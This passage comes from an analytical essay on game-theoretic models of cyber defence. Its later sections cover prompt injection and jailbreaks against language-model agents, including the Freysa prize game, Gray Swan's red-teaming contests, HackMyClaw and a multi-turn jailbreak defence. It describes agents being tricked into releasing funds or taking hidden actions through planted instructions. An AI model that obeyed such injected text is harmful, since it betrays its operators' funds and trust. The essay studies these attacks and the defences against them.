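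Training is hard because a move can involve any group of machines, and 20 machines form more than a million groups. The program in Lanier and Vorobeychik's study considers the machines one at a time. For each machine, it estimates the long-run value of every possible move, keeps the best five, and picks one of them at random with a bias towards the higher values. It then combines the choices for all the machines into a single move. Lanier and Vorobeychik acknowledge that this shortcut can miss an attack that is worthwhile only if the attacker hits two machines together.

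Filling in the table takes the most computation. Ten policies on each side make 100 pairings, and one more policy on each side adds another 21. In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) simulate only the pairings that matter most to the equilibrium and train a model to predict the others. They measure the result by its exploitability, the most that either player could gain by switching to another policy in the table.

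An older theorem limits exploitability to twice the largest error in the payoff table. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.4 in a single payoff would allow exploitability of 0.8, which is close to useless as a guarantee. Lanier and colleagues prove that an error affects the defender only in proportion to how often the equilibrium attacker uses the policy with the wrong payoff. If the attacker uses it 5 per cent of the time and the other payoffs are exact, the defender's limit falls to 2 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.04. In tests on three artificial games, the new limits were four to six times tighter than the old one. With the smallest simulation budgets, the method also found the least exploitable strategies in CyGym and in a new game whose machines are language-model agents.

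These guarantees cover only the policies in the table, not attacks that training never found. *PoolFlip* (2025), which uses this method to train defenders for FlipIt, describes the method's application to network defence as still in its early stages.

### What the trained defender saved

Lanier and Vorobeychik compared their trained defender with one that does nothing and one that follows a routine of scanning every seven days and doing a full reset every 30. In a second version of the game, the attacker also has a zero-day, a way of exploiting a flaw that the defender doesn't know about. The table gives average payoffs against the trained attacker.

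| Defender | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff, zero-day | Attacker's payoff, zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | −14.7 | 1,328 | −32.4 | 612 |
| None | −38.4 | 1,274 | −108.4 | 954 |
| Routine | −442.2 | 840 | −1,500.1 | 780 |

The trained defender lost 62 per cent less than the passive one in the first game and 70 per cent less in the second. But in the first game it didn't reduce the attacker's payoff, which was slightly higher than against no defence, by a margin about as large as the random variation elsewhere in the results. An attacker that never moved still got 971 against the trained defender, nearly three-quarters of the trained attacker's payoff, because machines hijacked before the start keep adding to the attacker's payoff. Some of the defender's gain may also come from the scoring, since the defender gets 0.30 each time it cleans a hijacked machine,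 even if the attacker recaptures it in the next step.

The routine defence reduced the attacker's payoff in both games, but it was many times worse for the defender than doing nothing. In the zero-day game, a defender using it lost about 1,486 even when the attacker made no moves, so attacks caused almost none of the loss. It is unclear what did. If a step is a day, the routine involves four scans and one reset, which under the listed values would reduce the defender's payoff by at most 60 for 20 machines. The result is therefore weak evidence against regular maintenance in a real company.

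The trained strategies' payoffs against each other also vary little, with a reported spread of about 0.001 in the first game. Such a small spread is surprising because machines join and leave the simulated network at random, and it suggests the test games may have followed nearly the same course each time.

Lanier and Vorobeychik then changed the conditions and trained both sides again. As the value of completed work rose from 0.1 to 10 per task, the defender scanned less, because each scan delayed work that was worth more. It also scanned less as the penalty for defensive moves increased, and in extreme cases it stopped defending. In larger networks the attacker compromised more machines, but the defender again scanned less, since one scan covered a smaller share of the attacker's possible locations. A rational defender can therefore have more intrusions than a careful one and still score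 higher on its own objective.

The zero-day experiments address the problem of unlisted moves, which the Sandia exercise exposed. In CyGym the attacker draws one secret exploit from a known list, which makes the exploit part of the attacker's type in a Bayesian game. A longer list helped the defender when the total number of flaws in the network stayed fixed, because each exploit then worked on fewer machines, but it helped the attacker when the number of flaws grew with the list. Knowing which exploit the attacker held was most valuable when the list was short. The defender still has to know the list, which would not have included the hole in Sandia's agents.

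### Counting alerts when some are false

CyGym's defender has a traffic score for every machine, but a defender may have only a stream of alerts, some of them false. *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and colleagues, 2022) models this problem with two moves for each player. In each step, the attacker either infects another machine or stops and gains one point per infected machine, while the defender loses the same number. The defender either waits or shuts the network down, which gives both players zero. But the defender receives a large penalty for shutting down when nobody is attacking, so it waits until the number of alerts reaches a threshold.

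Let *p* be the probability that an attack sets off an alert, and *q* the probability of a false alert in any step. During an attack, the chance of at least one alert in a step is *p* + *q* − *pq*. The first genuine alert takes 1/*p* steps on average, and the threshold is the number of alerts to expect by then:

threshold = (1/*p*) × (*p* + *q* − *pq*), with 1/*p* rounded up and the result rounded down

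Suppose *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.3. The chance of an alert is then 0.44 per step, so five steps produce 2.2 alerts on average. The defender shuts down at the second alert. An attacker who can see the count stops as that alert arrives, having infected about 4.5 machines on average. It always keeps them, because the attacker wins ties in this model.

An attacker who knows *p* and *q* but can't see the count has to decide in advance when to stop. The study's formula, (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/*p*, gives a stopping point of 2.8 machines, or three in practice. This attacker escapes in about 81 per cent of games and averages 2.4 machines across all games. Hiding the count from the attacker nearly halves the defender's loss, even though the threshold stays the same.

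Galinkin and colleagues simulated both attackers, and a third who started with no knowledge and had ten attempts to learn, for 400 combinations of *p* and *q*. Attackers with full knowledge did much better than the others. Those with limited knowledge did very poorly unless they could first scout the target or practise on it. When the detector caught most attacks, extra false alerts made little difference to the attacker, so Galinkin and colleagues suggest that a detector that raises more false alerts may be acceptable if it also catches more attacks.

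That conclusion is based only on networks under attack. Because the defender never resets its count of alerts, false alerts alone will eventually push the count past any fixed threshold. With *q* at 0.3 and no attacker present, the second false alert arrives after about seven steps on average, and the defender then makes the serious mistake of shutting down a clean network.

### Does it pay to expect the worst?

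Security teams often plan for an opponent who knows everything. Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, tested this approach on simulated networks of 50 machines. The attacker spreads ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, and wins by taking over more than 80 per cent of the machines. The defender wins by removing the attacker or holding out until the time limit.

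Two defenders were trained by reinforcement learning. The "optimistic" one practised against an attacker that could see only the machines it held and their neighbours, and the "pessimistic" one against an attacker that could see everything the defender saw. Each defender trained for 3,000 games and then played 500 test games in each setting.

The optimistic defender did better on average across the tests. The pessimistic defender used 42 per cent of its moves to restore machines, the most expensive option, compared with 33 per cent for the optimist, which put more effort into making machines harder to attack. With the costs set in the study, this made the pessimist's average cost per move only slightly higher, at about 4.3 compared with 4.0 for the optimist. A win was worth 5,000, so the extra cost matters much less than the games the pessimist failed to win.

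The result is consistent with von Neumann's theorem, which supports preparing for the worst possible opponent in a zero-sum game, because the theorem assumes that the player finds the best strategy and the pessimist didn't. The all-seeing attacker learned to beat the pessimist early in training, and the pessimist learned to lose slowly instead of finding a way to win. The scoring may have encouraged this, because Galinkin and colleagues reduced the penalty for a defender that came closer to surviving. Training the pessimist for up to 10,000 games made its test results worse. A perfect response to the all-seeing attacker would do at least as well against that attacker as the optimist's defence, so the pessimist's worse performance is partly a failure of training.

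Both defenders also did well against a scripted attacker that neither had faced before. Training against an attacker that learns appears to prepare defenders for scripted ones too.

Galinkin and colleagues then varied the attacker's optimism. Their attacker combines three plans: its ordinary one, a best-case plan learned against a defender who does nothing, and a worst-case plan learned against a defender who sees every move. It starts with full confidence in the ordinary plan. Each time it sees the defender retake a machine, that confidence drops, first to a half and then to a sixth, and the attacker relies more on the other two plans. It weights those two according to how strongly it estimates the defender suspects an intrusion.

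This caution rarely helped the attacker. Against the optimistic defender, it made attackers with little knowledge slightly worse off and attackers who could see everything slightly better off. Against the pessimistic defender, it made both kinds worse off. Yet the pessimistic defender also lost considerably more to the cautious attacker with little knowledge than to the same attacker playing normally. Both sides can do worse at once because the game isn't zero-sum. Each side's payoff is reduced for its own moves, and that reduction isn't added to the other side's payoff.

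### Ransomware when both sides have AI

The players in these games learn before the contest and then stop. Li and Liao (2025), in *Does AI Benefit Cyberattackers More?*, simulated a ransomware gang and nine targets whose AI keeps improving for 100 rounds. The targets' data is worth between 100 and 900, and an attack costs a fifth of the value of the data. If the attacker's AI level is *A* and the target's is *T*, an attack succeeds with this probability:

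1 − e^(−*A*/*T*)

All players start at the same level, which gives the attacker a 63 per cent chance of success. An attacker at twice the target's level has an 86 per cent chance, and one at half the target's level has a 39 per cent chance. The first ransom demand is 40 per cent of the data's value. The attacker raises the demand by 10 per cent after each payment and lowers it by 10 per cent after each refusal. A target pays whenever the demand does not exceed the value of its data.

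In the run that Li and Liao describe in detail, the attacker's money grew over the 100 rounds, with some setbacks. The attacker's AI stayed ahead of two targets throughout and overtook four others that had led at first. Two targets gained a lasting lead, and one caught up late. Li and Liao report that profits also rose in other runs. They conclude that AI is more likely to benefit attackers, probably because the attacker learns from all nine targets while each target learns only from its own experience.

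Much of this profit comes from the assumed prices. Once the demand reaches the value of the data, the adjustment rule mostly alternates between a demand that the target pays and one that it refuses, so a successful attack earns about half the data's value on average. When both sides have equal AI, an attack succeeds with probability 0.63 and costs one-fifth of the data's value, so the expected profit is 0.63 × 0.5 − 0.2, or about 12 per cent of that value. Attacks become unprofitable only when the target's AI level is about twice the attacker's. If an attack cost two-fifths of the data's value, the attacker would lose money against an equal opponent.

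The learning rule is also doubtful. Li and Liao write that past success speeds up the attacker's learning, but in their formula the success rate only multiplies a random number between −0.5 and 0.5. If that number is as likely to be negative as positive, success makes the attacker's learning more variable but no faster on average.

The targets make only one strategic choice, whether to pay, and each payment is rational on its own. But the attacker chooses targets partly by how often they have paid before. A target that always refused would lose its data in the first few attacks, but it would then look unprofitable and the attacker would leave it alone. A policy of refusal would therefore work as a commitment, like the robot's checking rate.

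Li and Liao cite ransomware revenue as partial support for the model. Victims paid a record 1.25 billion US dollars in 2023. Revenue fell in 2024 after police action against two large gangs, although the number of victims named on the gangs' websites reached a new high. The model doesn't include police action, so it can't reproduce the fall in revenue.

### When the bigger spender takes the machine

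Unlike the ransomware targets, defenders in *A Formal and Deployable Gaming Operation to Defend IT/OT Networks* (Pal, Bluestein and colleagues, 2025) can choose how much to spend on defence. In this game, designed for power grids and factories, each side chooses only how much of its resources to commit to each machine, without seeing the other's plan. Whichever side commits more to a machine controls it, the defender wins ties, and neither side recovers what it committed.

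Some parts of the network fail if any one of their machines falls, while others have backups and fail only if every machine in the group falls. The attacker gains *a* by breaking at least one part, and the defender gains *d* only by holding them all. The outcome depends on the defender's relative strength:

strength = *d* / (*a* × *N*)

To find *N*, add 1 for each machine without a backup and 1/*n* for each group of *n* machines that back one another up. If the strength is at least 1, the attacker's equilibrium payoff is zero and the defender's is *d* × (1 − 1/strength). If the strength is below 1, the defender's payoff is zero and the attacker's is *a* × (1 − strength).

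Suppose a small plant has three machines without backups and one pair that back each other up, so *N* is 3.5. Keeping the plant running is worth 7 to the defender, and stopping it is worth 1 to the attacker.

| Network | *N* | Strength | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three single machines and one pair | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Four pairs | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Eight single machines and one pair | 8.5 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 |

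Backups help because the attacker must put more effort than the defender into both machines of a pair, while every extra machine without a backup gives the attacker another way in. At a strength of 2, the attacker makes no effort half the time. Otherwise it concentrates on one randomly chosen target, while the defender has to spread its effort across the network. So even a defender with a clear advantage gets attacked and sometimes loses. The calculation leaves out the cost of the backup machines, which are worth buying in this case only if they cost less than 1.5 in total.

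Pal and colleagues also simulated networks of 500 machines, giving the attacker 75 units of effort and the defender 35. The attacker first spends 1 unit on each of the 25 most important machines, ranked for example by their number of connections. It then spreads to their neighbours, spending half a unit on each. A direct attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time against an unprotected machine and 10 per cent of the time against one with a unit of defence.

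Defenders who protected the most important machines had median results about 20 to 80 per cent better than those who protected machines at random or not at all. The assumed probabilities make some advantage almost certain. A defender who ranks machines as the attacker does can protect all of the attacker's first 25 targets and expect to lose two or three of them, instead of 22 or 23. The shape of the network mattered more than the choice of ranking, and tree-shaped networks resisted infiltration best. The simulation doesn't test the equilibrium, because both sides follow fixed rules and a machine can fall even when the attacker hasn't outspent the defender.

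### What it takes to keep an intruder out

An attacker stays away only if it would lose more than it gained by attacking. CyGym and the alert-counting game list no deduction from the attacker's payoff for attacking, so even a perfect defender can only limit the damage, as with the robot's publicity seeker. In Galinkin and colleagues' ransomware game, a move takes at most 6 from the attacker's payoff and the attacker can win 5,000, so the deduction hardly matters. The deduction is substantial only in the other two models. In Li and Liao's model, a target escapes attack by having much better AI or a reputation for refusing to pay. In Pal and colleagues' model, a strong defender sometimes deters the attacker.

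Few of the studies test how far their conclusions depend on the values and costs they assume. Lanier and Vorobeychik varied the value of work and the cost of defence, and both changed how often the defender scanned. Galinkin and colleagues multiplied all their costs by a common factor and found that the defender's learned strategy stayed the same. This suggests that the choice of unit does not matter, but it does not test the effect of changing the cost of restoring a machine relative to protecting it, which they kept fixed.

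The simulated intruders are also limited. CyGym's attacker chooses between probing, attacking and waiting, and an attack on a machine with the right flaw always succeeds. The attacker can't write a convincing email, search stolen documents for passwords or invent a new kind of attack during an intrusion. More detailed simulators exist, but they are slower, and finding each equilibrium takes many runs. Lanier and colleagues point out that faster simulators usually gain their speed by leaving out details of machines and traffic that the analysis may need.

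An intermediate test is to train a defender in a simulation and then try it on an emulated network, which runs real operating systems and software. Lanier and Vorobeychik say that CybORG, an earlier simulator, supports this, but they chose pure simulation for CyGym because emulation is harder to adapt to new networks and produces a lot of irrelevant data. None of the five simulations tested its defender on a working network or against a human intruder.

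## Do the models fit attempts to trick language-model agents?

CyGym's simulated intruder chose among three moves and couldn't write a convincing email, which may be all a hacker needs to attack a language-model agent. Such an agent is a large language model with tools that might let it send messages, run code or move money. It receives its operator's instructions as text, the same form as everything it reads while it works. A hacker can therefore put a command in an email, a web page or a file and hope that the agent obeys it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the command is in material that the agent reads on a user's behalf.

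The delivery robot's hacker could only forge a command or refrain, but a hacker writing to a language-model agent has far more moves. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ different 100-word messages, too many to list in a payoff table. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this an "enormous space of possible natural language attacks". The double oracle method doesn't need the whole table, but it does need a way to find good replies, and any search can try only a tiny share of the possible texts.

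The same message may also work once and fail the next time, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The robot's operator set the odds for its random actions, but nobody sets the odds that a language-model agent will obey a hostile message, and those odds change with the wording.

### A prize for persuading an agent

Freysa, a game that opened on 22 November 2024, charged players for each attempt to trick a language-model agent. Its developers gave the agent control of a pool of cryptocurrency and told it never to release the money. Anyone could pay to send the agent a message, and a player who got it to transfer the pool kept the money. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78 per cent more, up to a limit of $4,500. The pool received 70 per cent of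 every fee. After 482 messages from 195 players, one player misled the agent about what one of its functions did, and it paid out $47,316.05.

The last fee was $444.36, according to Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*. A player who sends a message at that price breaks even if the chance of success, *p*, satisfies

*p* × 47,316.05 = 444.36

which gives a *p* of about 0.94 per cent. Other reports differ slightly. Willison values the prize at about $45,000, and The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* gives the last fee as $449.22, but either figure leaves the break-even chance at 1 per cent or just below.

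Early players needed a much better chance of success than later ones to break even. If the pool started empty and grew only from fees, the tenth message cost $10.72 and could win about $73, so its sender needed a 15 per cent chance. The hundredth needed about 2 per cent and the 482nd about 1.1 per cent. The figure levels off there because the fee and the pool end up growing at the same rate, 0.78 per cent per message. Since the pool grows by 70 per cent of each fee, the fee settles at about 0.0078/0.7, or 1.1 per cent, of the pool. A player with a promising idea could therefore get better terms by waiting, but risked somebody else winning first.

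The same arithmetic gives a final pool of only about $37,000 and a last fee of about $420. The rest of the real prize must have come from somewhere else, such as an opening balance or a rise in the price of ether, the currency players paid in.

### What one success in 482 says about the players

The typical message was a bad bet on the prize. One success in 482 messages is a rate of 0.21 per cent, less than a quarter of the break-even chance. At that rate, the last message cost $444 and was worth about $98 on average. One success is weak evidence for a rate, but the 481 failures are more informative. If every message had had the break-even chance of 0.94 per cent, the probability of 481 failures in a row would have been only about 1 per cent.

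The winner's message may still have had a good chance of succeeding. The average would also be 0.21 per cent if nearly all the players had no chance and one had a considerable chance. Willison points out that anyone could inspect the agent's instructions and source code, so a skilled player could study the target before paying. A player who reached a 10 per cent chance that way would have paid $444 for an expected return of about $4,700. The attacker's type, in the Bayesian-game sense, matters more here than the average over all types.

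The other players may have overrated their chances, or they may have wanted something besides the money. A player with a 0.21 per cent chance who valued the entertainment or the publicity at $346 would have broken even on the last message. We can't tell from the payments alone whether players were overconfident or enjoyed the game. According to The Block, players could also win money without persuading the agent, because each of Freysa's games had a fallback that generally gave the last sender a larger share of the pool if time ran out. If a message had a 5 per cent chance of being the last and the last sender got a tenth of the pool, the fallback alone would be worth 0.5 per cent of the pool, and the break-even chance of persuading the agent would fall by about half.

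Freysa's instructions resemble a Stackelberg commitment in that the developers announced a single move, refusal, and let everyone inspect it, but the instructions could not guarantee that move. The delivery robot's commitment worked because its software carried out the checking rate exactly, whereas an instruction to a language model only makes the forbidden action less likely. The developers could have guaranteed refusal by removing the function that released the money, but then there would have been no contest.

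Human players won the next two games as well, with prizes of $12,920.08 and $20,843.04. In the second game the developers capped the fee at $20, so by the end a message needed at most a 0.15 per cent chance of success to be worth sending. Ordinary email costs the sender almost nothing, and an attacker who faces no fee and no penalty gains on average from any chance above zero. Freysa's fees therefore make it unusually easy to analyse but a poor guide to how often attackers will target an agent's inbox.

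### Searching ahead for harmful conversations

An attacker can also approach a goal over several messages, none of which looks harmful alone. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model this as a tree. The attacker sends a prompt, and the language model accepts it, rejects it or redirects the conversation to something safer. The attacker sees the reply and chooses the next prompt. Each path through the tree ends in a safe exchange, a blocked one or a jailbreak, in which the attacker gets the model to break its safety rules. A jailbreak is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and every other ending is worth 0 to both.

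The solution works backwards from the ends of the tree. If the attacker opens with a role-playing request, rejecting it gives the defender 0. Redirecting it keeps the conversation going, and if the attacker can then find a follow-up that the model accepts, the redirection is worth −1. A perfectly rational defender could redirect now and reject the follow-up later, but looking ahead matters because the model will make mistakes further down the tree.

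The payoffs also make a blocked conversation worth as much to the defender as a helpful one, so a model that rejected every message would play the game perfectly. The delivery robot's problem was interesting because the robot lost 1 for each check. Without a similar loss for refusing a harmless request, an operator can't use the game to decide how cautious the model should be.

Han and Zhu can't build the whole tree, so they sample it with the rapidly exploring random tree, a method from robotics. The program generates a random prompt, finds the most similar prompt already in the tree, writes a new one that lies between the two in meaning, and tests it on the model. The branch grows after a safe or redirected reply and stops after a rejection.

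The paper's defence, called the Purple Agent, uses this search against the attacker. Whenever a prompt gets a harmless reply, the defence simulates several possible follow-ups and stores any that would produce a jailbreak. It also stores prompts that have already produced one. It then rejects any prompt whose meaning is close to that of a stored prompt, defined as a cosine similarity of about 0.94 or more, where 1 means the two prompts' vectors point in the same direction.

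The aim is a local equilibrium. A conversation reaches one when a prompt has failed and the average success rate, *v*, of the close variations an attacker might try is no larger than a small tolerance, *ε*. When the prompt fails but *v* is high, Han and Zhu call the situation "fragile safety", because a slight rewording would probably have worked.

This condition is much weaker than a Nash equilibrium because it limits only the attacker's average success rate. If 3 per cent of the nearby variations succeed, the condition holds with *ε* at 0.03, yet an attacker who tries 100 of them independently has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The average also covers only the variations in the neighbourhood that the defender has searched, weighted by how likely the defender thinks the attacker is to choose each one, so it excludes attacks based on an unrelated idea.

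Han and Zhu tested the defence on four language models, with two automated attackers. The stronger attacker plays out several continuations and concentrates on those that produce the most jailbreaks. Over five runs of 200 rounds against DeepSeek-V3, it averaged 79.0 jailbreaks per run, and the defence cut this to 39.4. The table gives the results for the stronger attacker over 100 rounds.

| Model | Jailbreaks without the defence | Jailbreaks with the defence | Reduction |
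|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.4 | 17.7 | 62% |
| Qwen-Plus | 31.0 | 18.0 | 42% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.0 | 23.4 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.8 | 27.2 | 20% |

The reduction for Llama is no larger than the usual variation between runs. In the 200-round test, the defence blocked about 19 prompts per run, half because of simulated threats and half because of earlier jailbreaks. Blocking about 19 prompts can't directly account for 40 fewer jailbreaks. Some of the difference presumably comes from stopping the attacker's search before it reaches other harmful prompts, and some may be chance.

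Han and Zhu take the small number of blocks as a sign that the defence doesn't make the model less useful, but they count only the simulated threats and report no test on harmless messages. The simulated attacker also searches in much the same way as the real one, which favours the defence. The tests involved chat models without tools, so a jailbreak meant a forbidden reply rather than, say, a payment to a stranger.

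### What human attackers achieved

Large public contests supply the human attackers that those tests lack. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran two with support from government institutes and AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the first, held in March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second. The table also includes HackMyClaw, a much smaller challenge that the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval began in February 2026.

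| Contest | Participants | Models | Attempts | Successes | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 2025 | almost 2,000 | 22 | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 | 3.4% |
| Gray Swan, reported in 2026 | 464 | 13 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |
| HackMyClaw, 2026 | about 2,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 0 | 0% |

The two contests' success rates are not directly comparable. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers 44 scenarios in which participants could attack directly, by addressing the agent, or indirectly, by planting instructions in its data. Attacks succeeded in 12.7 per cent of user sessions, each of which could contain many attempts. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions and direct ones in 5.7 per cent. The second contest allowed only indirect attacks, and participants usually also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing what it had done.

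Every model in both contests was successfully attacked at least once. In the second contest, attackers' success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. They found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, which could be due to chance.

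For most of the contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts. This supports a simple model in which each attempt has the same fixed chance of success. At 0.5 per cent, an attacker needs 200 attempts on average for one success, and is almost certain to get one within 1,000. But the rate is an average over very different scenarios. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, so an operator who assumed a 0.5 per cent risk everywhere would overestimate the risk for some tasks and underestimate it for others.

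The attempts also differed in their chances of success, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. One family of nearly identical texts, all by one person, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful texts, many failed even on the model where they had first worked, although at least half succeeded again on the more resistant Claude and GPT models. The 44 texts that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Texts that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, never worked on Opus.

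A hacker may need hundreds of attempts to find a text that tricks an agent, but may then need only two to succeed again. Models that assume a fixed chance of success per attempt, including the Freysa calculation, leave out this change.

The prizes were small for the work involved. The 2025 contest offered $171,800, or less than 10 cents per attempt, and the second contest offered $40,000, or about 15 cents per attempt. The 2025 contest also had public leaderboards, so reputation probably motivated some participants too. A criminal who could empty a company's account would have far more reason to persist.

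HackMyClaw, a public challenge to extract a secret from Irarrázaval's email agent, had the opposite result. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reported 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in the first three days, without a leak. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reported 6,000 attempts by June, still without a leak. If all the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, this record would suggest a success rate below about 0.05 per cent.

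Irarrázaval says most of the attacks on his agent were one-shot attempts, and he considers a patient attacker with 20 exchanges more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. After about 500 emails, the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, also noted that it was probably in a security exercise, and it began to skip messages as likely attacks. In Bayesian-game terms, its belief that a sender was hostile had risen close to certainty. An assistant whose inbox is mostly genuine can't dismiss messages so freely. Willison thinks developers' training has made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against using such an agent where an attack could do irreversible damage.

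### Do agents that talk to one another need a new theory?

Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who advises Gray Swan and sits on OpenAI's board, thinks autonomous agents may pose unique challenges, especially when they start talking to one another. He concludes that they require a new kind of game theory (OODA Loop, *The AI Agent Era Requires a New Kind of Game Theory*). In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld also argue that AI agents differ in some ways from the players game theory traditionally studies, which they think creates both opportunities and difficulties.

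Prompt injection suggests one reason the models may fit poorly. In a signalling game, a message changes what the receiver believes but not the payoffs it pursues, whereas a hostile text can change what a language-model agent tries to do. If that agent then writes to another, its message may spread the attack, so that an agent that started on the defender's side is now acting for the attacker. Takeover games come closest to describing this, but their hacker has to break into each resource separately and doesn't use captured resources to attack others.

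Developers are starting to test agents among possible opponents. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which Beam, a language model made by Reflection, runs a vending business in the company's New York office. In a planned second phase, Beam will trade, lend and issue its own currency in a closed economy where some participants may be adversarial.

*Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) makes a broader case against the old assumptions. Zhu, who also worked on the conversation tree and *Flip the Cloud*, finds it increasingly untenable in cybersecurity to assume full rationality, perfect knowledge and fixed payoffs. Freysa violates all three assumptions. The agent gave away the money it was supposed to protect, its developers couldn't foresee the winning message, and the fee and the prize changed with every attempt.

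But game theorists relaxed these assumptions long before language models existed, by using Bayesian games, stochastic games and prospect theory. Zhu keeps all three in his account and recommends even the simple one-shot game as a baseline, because it shows the value of unpredictable defences and credible deterrence. He proposes building language models into the players' reasoning, which raises the separate question of how well such models play.

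The older games also remain usable if the modeller counts only the effects of texts instead of trying to list the texts themselves. Suppose an agent pays invoices, a successful fraud earns the hacker $1,000, and each attempt takes time worth $1 to the hacker. The agent falls for an attempt with probability *p*, and a person checks a random fraction *r* of its payments and catches every fraud among them. The hacker's expected profit per attempt is 1,000*p*(1 − *r*) − 1 dollars, so the operator deters attacks by checking at least a fraction 1 − 1/(1,000*p*) of payments.

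With *p* at 8.5 per cent, the highest rate in the second contest, the operator has to check 98.8 per cent of payments. With *p* at 0.5 per cent, the lowest, the share is 80 per cent, so a more resistant model would save the operator about a fifth of the checks. But if the hacker already has a text that works half the time, the share rises to 99.8 per cent and the saving disappears. The operator has to plan for the best text that a hacker might have, which no contest can reveal, and for payments of this size that means checking practically all of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar rule in the vending trial, where Andon Labs, which is evaluating Beam with Reflection, requires human approval for bank transfers.

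## Do real attackers behave as the models assume?

The invoice calculation, like most of the games before it, assumes a hacker who knows the odds and stops when an attack is no longer profitable. Experiments with paid participants, real intruders and language models suggest otherwise. People tend to repeat what has just worked and drop what has just failed, so a program can often predict them. But they adapt to a defender that predicts them, which limits how much the defender can gain.

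### Human attackers against four kinds of defender

In *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* (2020), Veksler, Buchler and colleagues recruited American adults through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant played an attacker against a computer for 50 rounds. In each round, the participant chose one of four attacks and the computer chose one of four defences. The table gives the probability that the attack succeeded.

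| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defence 1** | 15% | 45% | 50% | 90% |
| **Defence 2** | 55% | 10% | 90% | 45% |
| **Defence 3** | 50% | 90% | 15% | 45% |
| **Defence 4** | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |

Participants received 50 cents plus 5 cents for each successful attack. The published instructions don't include the probabilities, so participants had to learn from their wins and losses.

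The contest is effectively zero-sum. In equilibrium the attacker uses each attack a quarter of the time, and the defender uses the four defences with probabilities of about 27.5, 24, 27.5 and 21 per cent. Against a defender who does this, half of all attacks succeed, even if the attacker always makes the same one.

Forty participants faced each of four defenders. One defender kept to a fixed strategy and another played the equilibrium mixture. The other two tried to predict the individual attacker with a simple learning rule. The program gives each attack a value *U*, and after the participant tries that attack, it changes the value by

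α × (*R* − *U*)

where *R* is the result and α is the learning rate. Suppose α is 0.2, the value is 0.5, and a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A success raises the value to 0.6 and a failure lowers it to 0.4. The program expects the participant to favour attacks with high values and chooses its defence accordingly. One of the two predicting defenders also adjusted α to fit each participant.

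Veksler and colleagues measured how often each defender chose the best defence against the attack the participant made. Random play would do so 25 per cent of the time, and the equilibrium defender did no better or worse. The simpler predicting defender beat random play by about 7 percentage points, and the one with the adjustable learning rate beat it by about 5. The fixed defender did significantly worse than random play.

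Seven points is a small gain. On average, an attack succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time against the best defence and 62.5 per cent against the others. If attacks and wrong guesses are spread evenly over the table, each extra point of correct choices prevents half a point of successful attacks. The better predictor would cut the success rate from 50 to about 46.5 per cent, preventing fewer than two successful attacks in 50 rounds.

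### Attackers who adapt to prediction

The gain was small partly because participants changed their behaviour. When Veksler and colleagues ran their prediction programs on the records from all four groups, the programs predicted the moves of participants who had faced the fixed or equilibrium defender better than the moves of those who had faced a predictor.

In the last 20 rounds against the defender with the adjustable learning rate, the program predicted at least 40 per cent of choices for only 10 of the 40 participants. Five others made the predicted choice at most 10 per cent of the time. Veksler and colleagues believe that these five had worked out what the program would predict and avoided it. But if all 40 had chosen at random, three or four would be expected to score that low. One participant avoided the predicted attack 20 times in a row. A person choosing at random has about a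 0.3 per cent chance of doing this, but the chance that at least one person in a group of 40 would do it is about 12 per cent. The evidence that participants became less predictable is stronger than the evidence that any of them outguessed the program.

A second experiment tested whether a defender should hide its ability to predict. The defender played either the equilibrium mixture or a fixed strategy for the first 30 rounds, then used its predictions for the last 20.

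| Defender's play in the first 30 rounds | Participants the program could predict at least 40% of the time in the last 20 |
|---|---|
| Predicts from the start | 10 of 40 |
| Equilibrium mixture | 25 of 40 |
| Fixed strategy | 32 of 40 |

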